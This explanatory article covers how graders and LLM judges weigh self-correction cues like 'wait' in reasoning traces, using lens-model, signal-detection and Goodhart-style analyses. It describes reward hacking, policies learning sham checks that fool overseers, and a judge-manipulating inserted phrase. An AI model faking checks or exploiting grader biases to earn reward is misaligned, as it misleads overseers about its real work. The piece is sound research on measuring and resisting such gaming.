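# How graders read self-correction cues in AI reasoning, and how models can learn to fake them

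## Self-correction cues, graders and the lens model

A self-correction marker is a word or phrase, such as "wait", "actually" or "let me double-check", that a language model uses to signal doubt, checking or revision while it works on a problem. The markers are common in the output of reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. People and other language models read these traces, often to score them. A grader is any person or system that scores an output. A language model in that role is usually called a judge, and a grader whose task is to catch faults is called an overseer. Researchers study how well the markers indicate that a model has really corrected itself, and how much credit graders give for them. The two can differ widely, and the difference matters most when the model is also trained on the grader's scores.

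Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes this:

> 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the product is 408. Wait, let me check that. 24 × 10 is 240 and 24 × 7 is 168, which makes 408. Yes, 408.

A grader can see from the middle sentence that the trace contains a second calculation by a different route, but can't infer that the model found a mistake, since there was none to find. A grader who gives credit for carefulness usually wants to know whether the model would have noticed if the second sum had come to 418, and can't tell that from this trace. This hardly matters on a problem this small, because the grader can do the multiplication too, but on a forty-page proof the grader may have little besides such sentences to judge by.

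A re-check that leaves the earlier answer in place, like this one, is a confirmatory reflection. If the first line had given 398 and the second calculation had changed it to 408, the re-check would have been a corrective reflection. Performative self-correction is text that presents a check or a correction but changes neither the model's answer nor its measured belief (an estimate, taken partway through the trace, of the answer the model is heading for). Calling it "performative" does not imply any intent on the model's part.

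### Markers, rewards and graders

The markers vary from model to model. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how models that read images follow a path through a picture, lists "wait" and "actually" for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5, "hmm" and "need verify" for Kimi-K3, and bold headings containing words such as "revisit" or "mistake" for Gemini 3 Flash. It defines "self-correction frequency" as the average number of these strings per trace. This measure is convenient, but it counts announcements of corrections, so it reflects actual corrections only if the two occur together.

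Many reasoning models acquire their habits through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a problem several times. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version. The model R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. One rule compared the final answer with the known answer or, for code, ran the program against test cases. Another rule checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. The algorithm then subtracted the mean reward for the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward and divided the result by their standard deviation.

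If we ignore the tags and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, those 4 score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each value applies to the whole attempt, so if a right attempt contains a "wait", training makes the "wait" more likely along with everything around it, whether or not it helped.

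An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. No grader read R1-Zero's working for signs of care, but the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent at one point in training. In an example DeepSeek published, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. It then squares both sides just as it did in the first attempt, so the example shows a restart but not whether the restart fixed anything.

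Outcome rewards need a known answer, so for open-ended requests developers use learned graders, often a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which response people (or another language model) would prefer. DeepSeek used two on the later R1 model. The one for helpfulness scored only the final summary, and the one for harmlessness scored the entire response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek had seen policies exploit learned graders in large-scale training, so it did not use them for mathematics and code, and it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Such exploitation, where a policy earns a high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose, is called reward hacking. Graders that reward the appearance of checking are clearly open to it.

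### The lens model

Psychologists have long used the lens model to describe someone who must infer a hidden fact from imperfect signs. The model is usually named after Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, but *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, credits the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. Heider had little interest in experiment, and it was Brunswik who supplied the measurement.

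The cues, which the judge can see, are in the middle of the diagram. The criterion, the fact that the judge cares about but cannot observe, is on the left, and the judgment is on the right. Lines connect each cue to both sides, like rays through a lens. A cue's validity (Brunswik's "ecological validity") is the strength of its line to the criterion, and its utilization is the strength of its line to the judgment. Achievement is the match between judgment and criterion over many cases, usually expressed as a correlation.

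Kenneth Hammond brought the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. It might not have been higher because inkblots carry little information about intelligence or because the clinicians read them badly, and the lens model is meant to distinguish between these explanations.

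For a grader of reasoning traces, the criterion is whether the model really found an error and fixed it. The cues include the markers, a second calculation, a changed number, and the trace's length and tone. The judgment is the score. If a grader cares about a different criterion, such as whether the final answer is right, the validity of every cue has to be measured again. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) shows how wrong a guess can be. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, traces with a correct answer had a 1.6 to 1.7 percent probability of being in a revision-heavy state in their final stretch, compared with 9.5 to 9.9 percent for traces with a wrong answer. Late backtracking is thus a sign of a wrong answer on these problems. It may still be a fair sign that something had gone wrong and the model was trying to repair it, since hard problems are likely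 to produce both more revision and more failure.

Utilization has to be measured separately, and asking a judge about a cue is a poor way to find out whether the judge uses it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 language models scenarios in which two sources contradict each other and one has the better record of accuracy. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which account it supported, and they compared the accounts it supported before and after swapping the two records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices moved by 100 points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it 98.8 percent of the time, and its choices moved by 33 points.

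These scenarios involve conflicting reports, but the method applies directly to reasoning traces. To find out what weight a judge gives to "wait", an experimenter has to insert it into some traces, leave it out of otherwise identical ones and compare the scores. A judge's statement that it ignores such words is very weak evidence that it does. The weight a judge gives a cue can also depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing sources to the prompt, the effect of the swap grew by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, but there was no comparable change in a smaller model from the same family.

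### The lens model equation

In 1964 Ledyard Tucker gave the diagram the algebraic form that became standard. It starts from two linear regressions on the same set of cues. One predicts the criterion, with weights that reflect how the cues and the criterion are related in the world. The other predicts the judge's ratings, with weights that reflect the judge's habits. Each regression leaves a residual, the part it fails to predict. Achievement then breaks down as

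r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

where

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion;
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the multiple correlation of the cues with the criterion. For a grader it is how much the coded features of a trace could reveal, under the best linear weighting, about whether a correction took place;
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the multiple correlation of the cues with the judgments. It is high if the scores closely follow some fixed weighting of the cues, good or bad;
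- G, for matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the judge's weights are proportional to the true ones;
- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that the listed cues, or a linear combination of them, leave out.

If R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.9 and C = 0, achievement is 0.54 when G = 1 and 0.27 when G = 0.5.

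A two-cue example shows how a grader could have a G of 0.5. Suppose the only cues are the number of times "wait" occurs and the presence of a second, independent calculation, and that they are uncorrelated and standardized. The count of "wait" has a validity of 0 and the second calculation has a validity of 0.6, but the grader gives them weights of 0.78 and 0.45, respectively. The grader is highly systematic, with an R_s of about 0.9 (the square root of 0.78² + 0.45²). Since only the second calculation predicts anything, G is its weight divided by R_s, or 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

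Perfect consistency would raise this grader's achievement only from 0.27 to 0.30, while correct weights would double it. This difference is easy to miss with language-model judges, because it is easier to test whether a judge repeats its verdicts than whether it responds to what matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with small edits to either the style or the substance of a text. At a comparable level of stability, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for changing it when the substance changed.

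The term with C captures what a grader does beyond weighing surface features. A grader who redoes the multiplication uses information that no word count contains, and this shows up as agreement between the residuals. With C = 0.2 and the other figures as before, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.07. C also absorbs nonlinear rules. For example, a grader might sensibly count a "wait" only if a different number follows, and the regression will miss this rule unless the researcher codes the combination as a cue.

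### Typical values

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, pooled lens model statistics from 78 papers published since 1954, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) In the working paper, mean achievement was 0.55, mean G was 0.81 (median 0.91), mean R_s was 0.80, mean R_e was 0.79, and mean C was only 0.05.

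People do fairly well on average. Across tasks, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with consistency (0.52) or the predictability of the environment (0.40), so the judge's choice of weights accounted for more of the difference between good and bad performance than the difficulty of the task did. Inconsistency also lowered achievement. Judges averaged 0.55, whereas a linear model of each judge's own habits, applied without lapses, would have averaged 0.64.

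Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Matching was also poorer when cues were redundant, even after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues. A reasoning trace offers far more than three cues, and they overlap because long traces have room for more of every kind. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that, after allowing for differences between tasks, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but had no better weights.

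Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges improved most when they were told how the cues actually related to the criterion. They found no evidence that it helped to show judges how they had weighted the cues, or to tell them how each case had turned out. A person who grades traces and later learns only which final answers were right is getting this last kind of feedback.

These averages deserve some caution. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) objected that earlier meta-analyses had not corrected for measurement error. In their 31 studies, the correction raised the values of the components. Karelaia and Hogarth worried that most of the laboratory tasks used a handful of cues with little or no overlap, unlike the situations in which people ordinarily judge. The subjects were also people, judging such things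 as illness, share prices and violence. The figures therefore give a sense of scale for r_a and G, but they don't predict how a language model will grade another language model's arithmetic.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Correlations suit a grader who gives marks on a scale. Many experiments ask an overseer for a yes or a no instead: is there a fault in this trace? For such verdicts researchers use signal detection theory, which starts from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of faulty traces that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound traces that it flags by mistake. From these come

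d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how far apart faulty and sound traces look to the overseer. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault the overseer needs before raising the alarm. (This is a different thing from the criterion of the lens model, which is the hidden fact. The two traditions happened to settle on the same word.) A negative c belongs to an overseer who is quick to object.

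Imagine two overseers who each read 100 faulty traces and 100 sound ones.

| Overseer | Faulty traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1.0 | +0.5 |

A and B are equally accurate and equally able to tell good work from bad, but they would be poor substitutes for each other because A rejects half of all sound work, while B passes half of all errors. Real models can differ in the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on when to call a software tool. They found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, although gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

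If an overseer catches fewer errors after "let me check that" is added to every trace, the phrase may have made errors harder to see, lowering sensitivity (d'), or it may only have made the overseer more lenient, raising the criterion (c). Making the overseer stricter would correct the leniency, but if sensitivity had dropped, it would only trade missed errors for false alarms. The phrase could also make overseers more suspicious, a possibility that Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built into their experiment on overseers and accounts of claimed checking in *Beyond Accuracy*. The same analysis can be applied to the model writing the trace. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) treats "wait" as an alarm that a model may raise whether or not there is an error.

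The best threshold, and so the best value of c, depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. If one statement in ten is wrong and all the stakes are equal, the checker should object only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is true. The threshold should be lower if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. A test that counts only the errors caught favors whoever objects to everything, so a fair test must include sound work, preferably sound work that looks surprising. With few items, an overseer may flag all of the faulty traces or none of the sound ones, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number flagged and one to the total before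 dividing.

### No effect, trained to please, meant to deceive

When a grader gives credit for a re-check that turns out to be worthless, a critic might claim that the re-check had no effect, that training shaped it to please a grader, or that the model meant to deceive. People discussing "fake" reasoning easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Saying that a re-check had no effect is a causal claim about the trace. To support it, an experimenter can delete or corrupt the re-check and see whether the answer changes, or estimate the model's belief just before and just after it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which separates "decorative" steps from those that drive the answer, describes a model that writes out a self-verification, doesn't use it and gives a wrong answer. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a re-check was decorative, because there may have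 been no error to fix, as with 17 × 24. A fair test requires planting an error earlier in the trace and seeing whether the re-check catches it, since a re-check that would catch an error is working even when there is none to catch.

A single trace can't show that training shaped a self-correction to please a grader, because that is a claim about the model's history. A high frequency of the marker can't show it either, since language models learn from human writing, and humans write "wait" too. The natural test is to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with an outcome reward and the other with a grader who reads the trace. If the claim is right, the markers should increase more under the grader who reads, that grader should measurably reward them, and real corrections should increase less than the markers do. R1-Zero's "wait" is a counterexample to any blanket version of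 the claim, because its training had no grader whom the word could impress. The released R1 is a less clean case, since one of its reward models did score the reasoning. A self-correction that arose because a grader liked it may also still work, since rewarding checking sometimes produces real checking.

Intent requires the most evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) states that to deceive, an agent must mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Showing that a sham re-check meets this condition would require evidence that the model represented the check as undone, or the answer as wrong, at the moment it wrote the opposite. It would also help to show that the model's use of sham checks depends on its audience. An experimenter could tell the model in one condition that the grader will rerun every calculation, and in another that the grader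 will only skim, then compare the number of sham checks.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports similar experiments on guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of open models. Some behavior looked deceptive but arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for the deceptive option. Shkolnikov holds that even such a mechanism would not establish that the model was the agent of the deception.

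A model's private beliefs are the hardest part to determine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that reads "the grader will only skim" may start to write like a careless student because it took the sentence as an instruction to do so.

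## What happens to a cue when the grader rewards it

A cue's validity depends on the set of traces in which it is measured. Researchers might find that "let me double-check" goes along with real error-correction in a model's current traces, and a developer might then train the model with a grader who gives credit for the phrase. Training will change the model's traces, and because writing the phrase takes less work than doing a second calculation, the phrase can easily spread to traces where the model checks nothing. If that happens, the validity measured before training no longer holds.

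This is a case of Goodhart's law. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik trace the law to Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start to use it "for control purposes". The law doesn't specify how far the pattern will break down or what a grader can do about it, and answering those questions requires a model of how those being assessed respond.

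*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models pass-or-fail decisions as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant may alter what Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever doing so costs less than 2. For example, a school might choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. Parents who learned of the rule could then buy books just to get their children in.

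Suppose the school wants families that own more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If the pass mark is 101 books, every family with more than 61 will get in, buying books if necessary. If the school raises the mark to 140, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the rule again selects the right families (though one with 110 books now has to buy 30 more). Jury's rule is public, whereas a policy in training isn't shown the grader's rule. But secrecy gives limited protection, because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out, and a policy receives many decisions during training.

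Raising the pass mark separates the two groups here because every family pays the same price for a book. If some families could get books almost free, no pass mark would separate the groups cleanly.

### Uneven faking

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this uneven case. Each agent in the model has a natural action, which it would take if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can raise that action. An observer who sees a high action can't tell which of the two produced it. As the reward for high actions grows, the observer learns more from the action about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

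A small model of a grader and a reasoning trace shows the size of the effect. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let

x = q + e + w·g

where

- x is the cue, the amount of checking that a trace displays;
- q is the amount of checking the model really did, with variance 1;
- e is noise with variance 1, because the display is an imperfect sign of checking even before training;
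- w is the weight the grader gives the cue;
- g is the ease of faking, which varies from case to case with variance 1.

The variables q, e and g are independent of one another. Apart from the noise, this is the response Frankel and Kartik use in their work on manipulable data. They derive it from an agent who gains w·b and loses b²/(2g) by inflating the cue by b. The net gain is greatest at b = w·g.

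A policy faces no such penalty directly, but many training methods penalize it for moving away from its original behavior. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the original and trained models have identical output distributions and grows as the distributions move apart. If the amount of displayed checking is normally distributed on each problem, a KL penalty also makes the best shift proportional to w. The shift is largest on problems where the untrained model's display varied most, so that variation has the same role as g.

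The covariance of x and q is 1 and the variance of x is 2 + w², so the cue's validity is

1/√(2 + w²)

The cue's correlation with whether the model checked is 0.71 at w = 0, 0.58 at w = 1 and 0.41 at w = 2. Its correlation with the ease of faking, w/√(2 + w²), rises from 0 to 0.58 and then 0.82. At w = 2 the cue is a fairly good measure of how easily the model can fake it on a given problem, but a poor measure of whether the model checked.

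In lens model terms, the grader's reliance on the cue (its utilization) has made the cue a worse predictor of the criterion (its validity). The lens model equation takes the relation between cues and criterion as given, so it can describe the traces from before or after training, but it can't predict the later traces from the earlier ones.

### Three graders

How much weight should a grader give such a cue? Let the score be w·x plus an intercept, and let the grader try to match q. The intercept absorbs the average amount of faking, so only differences between cases matter. Measured from its mean, the error is −(1 − w)·q + w·e + w²·g, and the mean squared error is

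(1 − w)² + w² + w⁴

The last term is the damage done by faking. A grader who ignores the cue and gives every trace the average score has an error of 1.

A grader that doesn't account for faking fits a regression to traces from the untrained model, where w is 0, and gets a slope of 1/2, the covariance divided by the variance. The expected error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but it rises to 0.563 once training responds to the weight. It would be higher still if the intercept also came from the old traces, because the average level of faking would then inflate every score.

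Another grader responds to the change by refitting on the new traces and training the model again, and repeats this until the weight stops changing. Traces produced under weight w have a regression slope of 1/(2 + w²), so the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.444, then 0.455, then 0.453. It settles where w = 1/(2 + w²), or w³ + 2w = 1, which gives w ≈ 0.453 and an error of 0.547.

The last grader chooses a weight before training, taking into account how the model will respond to it, and then keeps it fixed. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives −2(1 − w) + 2w + 4w³ = 0, or 2w³ + 2w = 1. The solution is w ≈ 0.424, with an error of 0.544.

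The committed grader gives the cue the least weight because it is the only grader that accounts for the faking its weight causes. The refitting grader treats the faking in the latest traces as fixed, in which case the last term of the derivative would be 2w³. For the committed grader, the term is 4w³ because a higher weight both makes existing faking affect the score more and causes more faking.

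Frankel and Kartik explain the same result by dividing the error into two parts. One part comes from information the cue no longer carries, and the other comes from giving the cue the wrong weight.

| Grader | Weight | Error from lost information | Error from wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores faking | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.007 | 0.563 |
| Refits until stable | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0 | 0.547 |
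| Commits in advance | 0.424 | 0.541 | 0.003 | 0.544 |

The refitting grader has no error of the second kind, and lowering its weight slightly from 0.453 adds almost none. The same reduction recovers information at a steady rate, so a weight slightly below 0.453 works better. To stay there, the grader has to stop refitting, because a regression on the traces produced under a weight of 0.424 gives a slope of 0.459, and a grader who keeps adopting the fitted slope ends up back at 0.453.

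The gain from commitment is tiny in this example, where faking is fairly hard. If faking is three times as easy (3w·g in place of w·g), a grader who ignores the faking has an error of 1.06 and would do better to ignore the cue. Refitting gives a weight of 1/3 and an error of 0.667, and commitment gives a weight of 0.287 and an error of 0.652, so most of the improvement still comes from noticing the faking. Commitment matters much more in some of the cases that Frankel and Kartik analyze, where the agents with the least of the desired quality game the most. They give the example of sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. In the extreme case, the refitted rule is almost useless and the committed rule is almost perfect.

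Repeated refitting may never settle on one weight. If faking is ten times as easy, the refitting grader's weight ends up alternating between about 0.46 and 0.04. A high weight encourages faking, so the next refit lowers the weight. The faking then stops, and refitting on the clean traces raises the weight again. Machine-learning researchers study such loops as "performative prediction", where a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point, which generally differs from the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a problem with a sharp threshold where the best value is 1/2 but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

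### Equal faking, saturation and distrust

If g is the same in every case, faking adds a constant to every trace, and the validity stays at 0.71 whatever the weight. This wouldn't affect a grader who ranks traces, or R1-Zero's training algorithm, which cancels the constant when it subtracts the mean. But a grader with a fixed pass mark would pass more traces. If the mark was one standard deviation above the old mean, 16 percent of traces passed before training, and faking worth one standard deviation raises this to 50 percent with no additional checking. Raising the mark by the same amount corrects this, as in the school example.

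In the illustration, the display can also grow without limit, but a grader may register only whether a marker is present. Suppose half of all traces contain a real check, and the marker at first appears in 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the others. A trace with the marker then has an 80 percent chance of containing a check. If training raises the two frequencies to 95 and 60 percent, that chance falls to 61 percent. A trace without the marker now has only an 11 percent chance of containing a check, down from 20 percent at first, but fewer such traces remain. Once every trace carries the marker, the chance is 50 percent, the same as for a trace picked at random. Frankel and Kartik call the analogous case, where many people reach the maximum score on a test, "pooling at the top". In a simple version of it, they again find that the grader should respond less to the data than a refitted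 grader would.

A grader who distrusts the marker gives it a negative weight, and training then suppresses it. The validity formula contains w², so in the illustration a weight of −1 lowers validity to 0.58, just as a weight of +1 does. The model may check as often as before without announcing it, and a grader who looks for announcements will miss those checks. The penalty can also make the distrust accurate. If the model responds to it most strongly on the problems where it really checks, the markers will disappear mainly from the good traces, and those that remain will indicate poor ones. Frankel and Kartik's model allows for stable negative weights of this kind, but the best weight a grader can commit to in advance is always positive in that model.

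### Reward over-optimization

The illustration deals with what a grader can learn from a cue. Work on reward models has instead measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as training pushes the grader's score up. The early reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

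The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimization should also help. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining add β·d·log k to the final gold score.

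Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to discuss several reasons for the gap between the two scores. One is that part of any high score is luck, so the true quality of the selected answers rises by less than the score does. In the illustration, with w at 0, a trace that displays one more unit of checking contains on average only half a unit more, which is why even the grader who ignores faking uses a weight of 0.5. This effect alone can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies scoring answers unlike those they were trained on. For example, a proxy trained on examples where longer answers were always better may continue to reward length far beyond the range of those examples.

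Faking is closest to a third effect, in which a feature and quality share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. Likewise, a model that doubts its result may write "wait" and then check, but writing "wait" doesn't necessarily make it check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that state "I have ensured safety" because the words match the grader's rubric, without doing the reasoning. In the remaining effect, the model deliberately manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt.

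A reward model can withstand more optimization when it is trained on more preference comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million therefore only doubles the safe K and raises the attainable improvement by about 40 percent, so collecting more labels is a slow way to make a grader safe to optimize against.

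*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the loss of validity in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. The illustration contains no reward hacking by this definition, because q never falls and the grader only loses the ability to see it. Hacking would begin if the model started to check less because displays of checking earned the same credit.

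### Where real training differs

In the illustration, the policy fakes the right amount as soon as the grader sets a weight. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the policy has already produced, so the policy may have to discover faking through exploration, which could be slow. If it writes a sham check in one attempt out of 1,000 and makes 16 attempts at each question, only about 1.6 percent of questions will include one. Faking may spread quickly once the policy discovers it, though. If the sham check scores 1 and the other 15 attempts score 0, R1-Zero's way of standardizing rewards gives it a value of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each successful attempt when 4 of the 16 succeed.

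*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on coding problems whose scoring had known loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole. Models that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later, and onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and chance. Sampling more attempts per problem made onset earlier, as expected if hacking is delayed until the model discovers the loophole. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that gave a judge a known bias. No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings, probably because the rewarded behavior was rare there. A grader who measures a cue's validity early in training may therefore find it intact and wrongly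 conclude that the cue is robust.

The illustration also holds the amount of real checking constant. In training, rewarding displayed checking may increase q, because the easiest way for some models to produce a convincing check is to carry one out. Frankel and Kartik note that their advice can reverse when the manipulation is useful, as when a school wants its pupils to study for the test. A grader in this position might reasonably give the marker more weight than its validity justifies, provided that real corrections increase as the marker becomes more common.

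## How judges react to text that claims reflection or checking

In the illustration with a grader and a trace, the outcome depended on w, the weight the grader gives to displayed checking. Language-model judges also give weight to such displays, and two experiments found effects in opposite directions. In one, a phrase imitating hesitation moved judges towards the answer that followed it. In the other, longer accounts of careful checking made overseers more likely to reject the work they accompanied.

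### A phrase between two answers

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares five judges. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b reason at length before giving a verdict, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 do not. R1 belongs to the same family as V3, and R1-70b is built from Llama 3.3, so each reasoning model has a non-reasoning relative. The judges picked the answer they preferred from each pair in four public preference datasets (Emerton-DPO, Orca-DPO, Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO), where human labels mark one answer of each pair as better.

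The judges had a position bias even without an inserted phrase. Wang and colleagues put the better answer first in one condition and second in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the first condition before the slash and in the second condition after it.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 61 / 93 | 59 / 79 |
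| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 / 85 | 71 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 73 / 78 |
| R1-70b | 61 / 72 | 73 / 68 | 81 / 86 | 62 / 71 |
| GPT-4o | 84 / 70 | 73 / 69 | 82 / 76 | 69 / 76 |

On Emerton-DPO, V3 chose the second answer 93 percent of the time when it was better and 61 percent when it was worse. Wang and colleagues describe the preference for later answers as a trait of reasoning models, but V3, which is not a reasoning model, shows it most strongly, and R1-70b, which is one, favored earlier answers on Orca-DPO. Training data may be a better explanation. Llama 3.3 favored the first answer on Emerton, where it was right on 90 percent of pairs when the better answer came first and 65 percent when it came second, while its descendant R1-70b favored the second.

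Training data for reasoning models usually puts a long stretch of reasoning before the final answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the judges therefore treated the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers and measured position bias again on the preference datasets. The DeepSeek-family judges, including V3, shifted towards the later answer, which Wang and colleagues call "superficial reflection bias". They show the size of the effect only in a chart, so its direction is clearer than its magnitude.

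The experiment put the phrase between the two answers, outside both, so it doesn't show what effect a "wait" inside a reasoning trace would have. In ordinary writing, someone who gives one answer, writes "wait" and then gives another is withdrawing the first. A judge that reads the inserted phrase this way is mistaking two competing answers for one author's draft and revision, but it isn't rewarding reflection itself.

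Expressing doubt in an answer may even lower its score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most LLM judges were biased against answers containing epistemic markers (phrases that convey how sure the writer is), especially markers of doubt. Human judges do not penalize doubt in this way, according to the summary of that work in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026).

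Some of the shift might also come from inserting a sentence, whatever it says. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant sentences such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" to one of the two answers. R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 68 to 56 percent when the sentence was in the better answer and rose to 82 percent when it was in the worse one. Wang and colleagues don't describe a test with a neutral sentence between the answers, which would have shown how much of the shift was due to the reflective wording.

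The researchers tested three remedies for biased judging: a system prompt that warns about particular biases, five worked examples of unbiased judging, and a general instruction to look for bias in one's own reasoning. The tests used Truthy-DPO and a set of chemistry questions, and covered four biases: deference to a claimed majority, deference to a cited authority, position bias, and distraction by irrelevant sentences. None of the tests included the "wait" phrase. The largest average gain on Truthy-DPO, 27 percentage points, came from using worked examples against deference to a claimed majority. Position bias most resembles the phrase effect, and in the position bias tests the remedies changed average accuracy on Truthy-DPO by between −5 and +4 points.

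### Claims of checking in an audit

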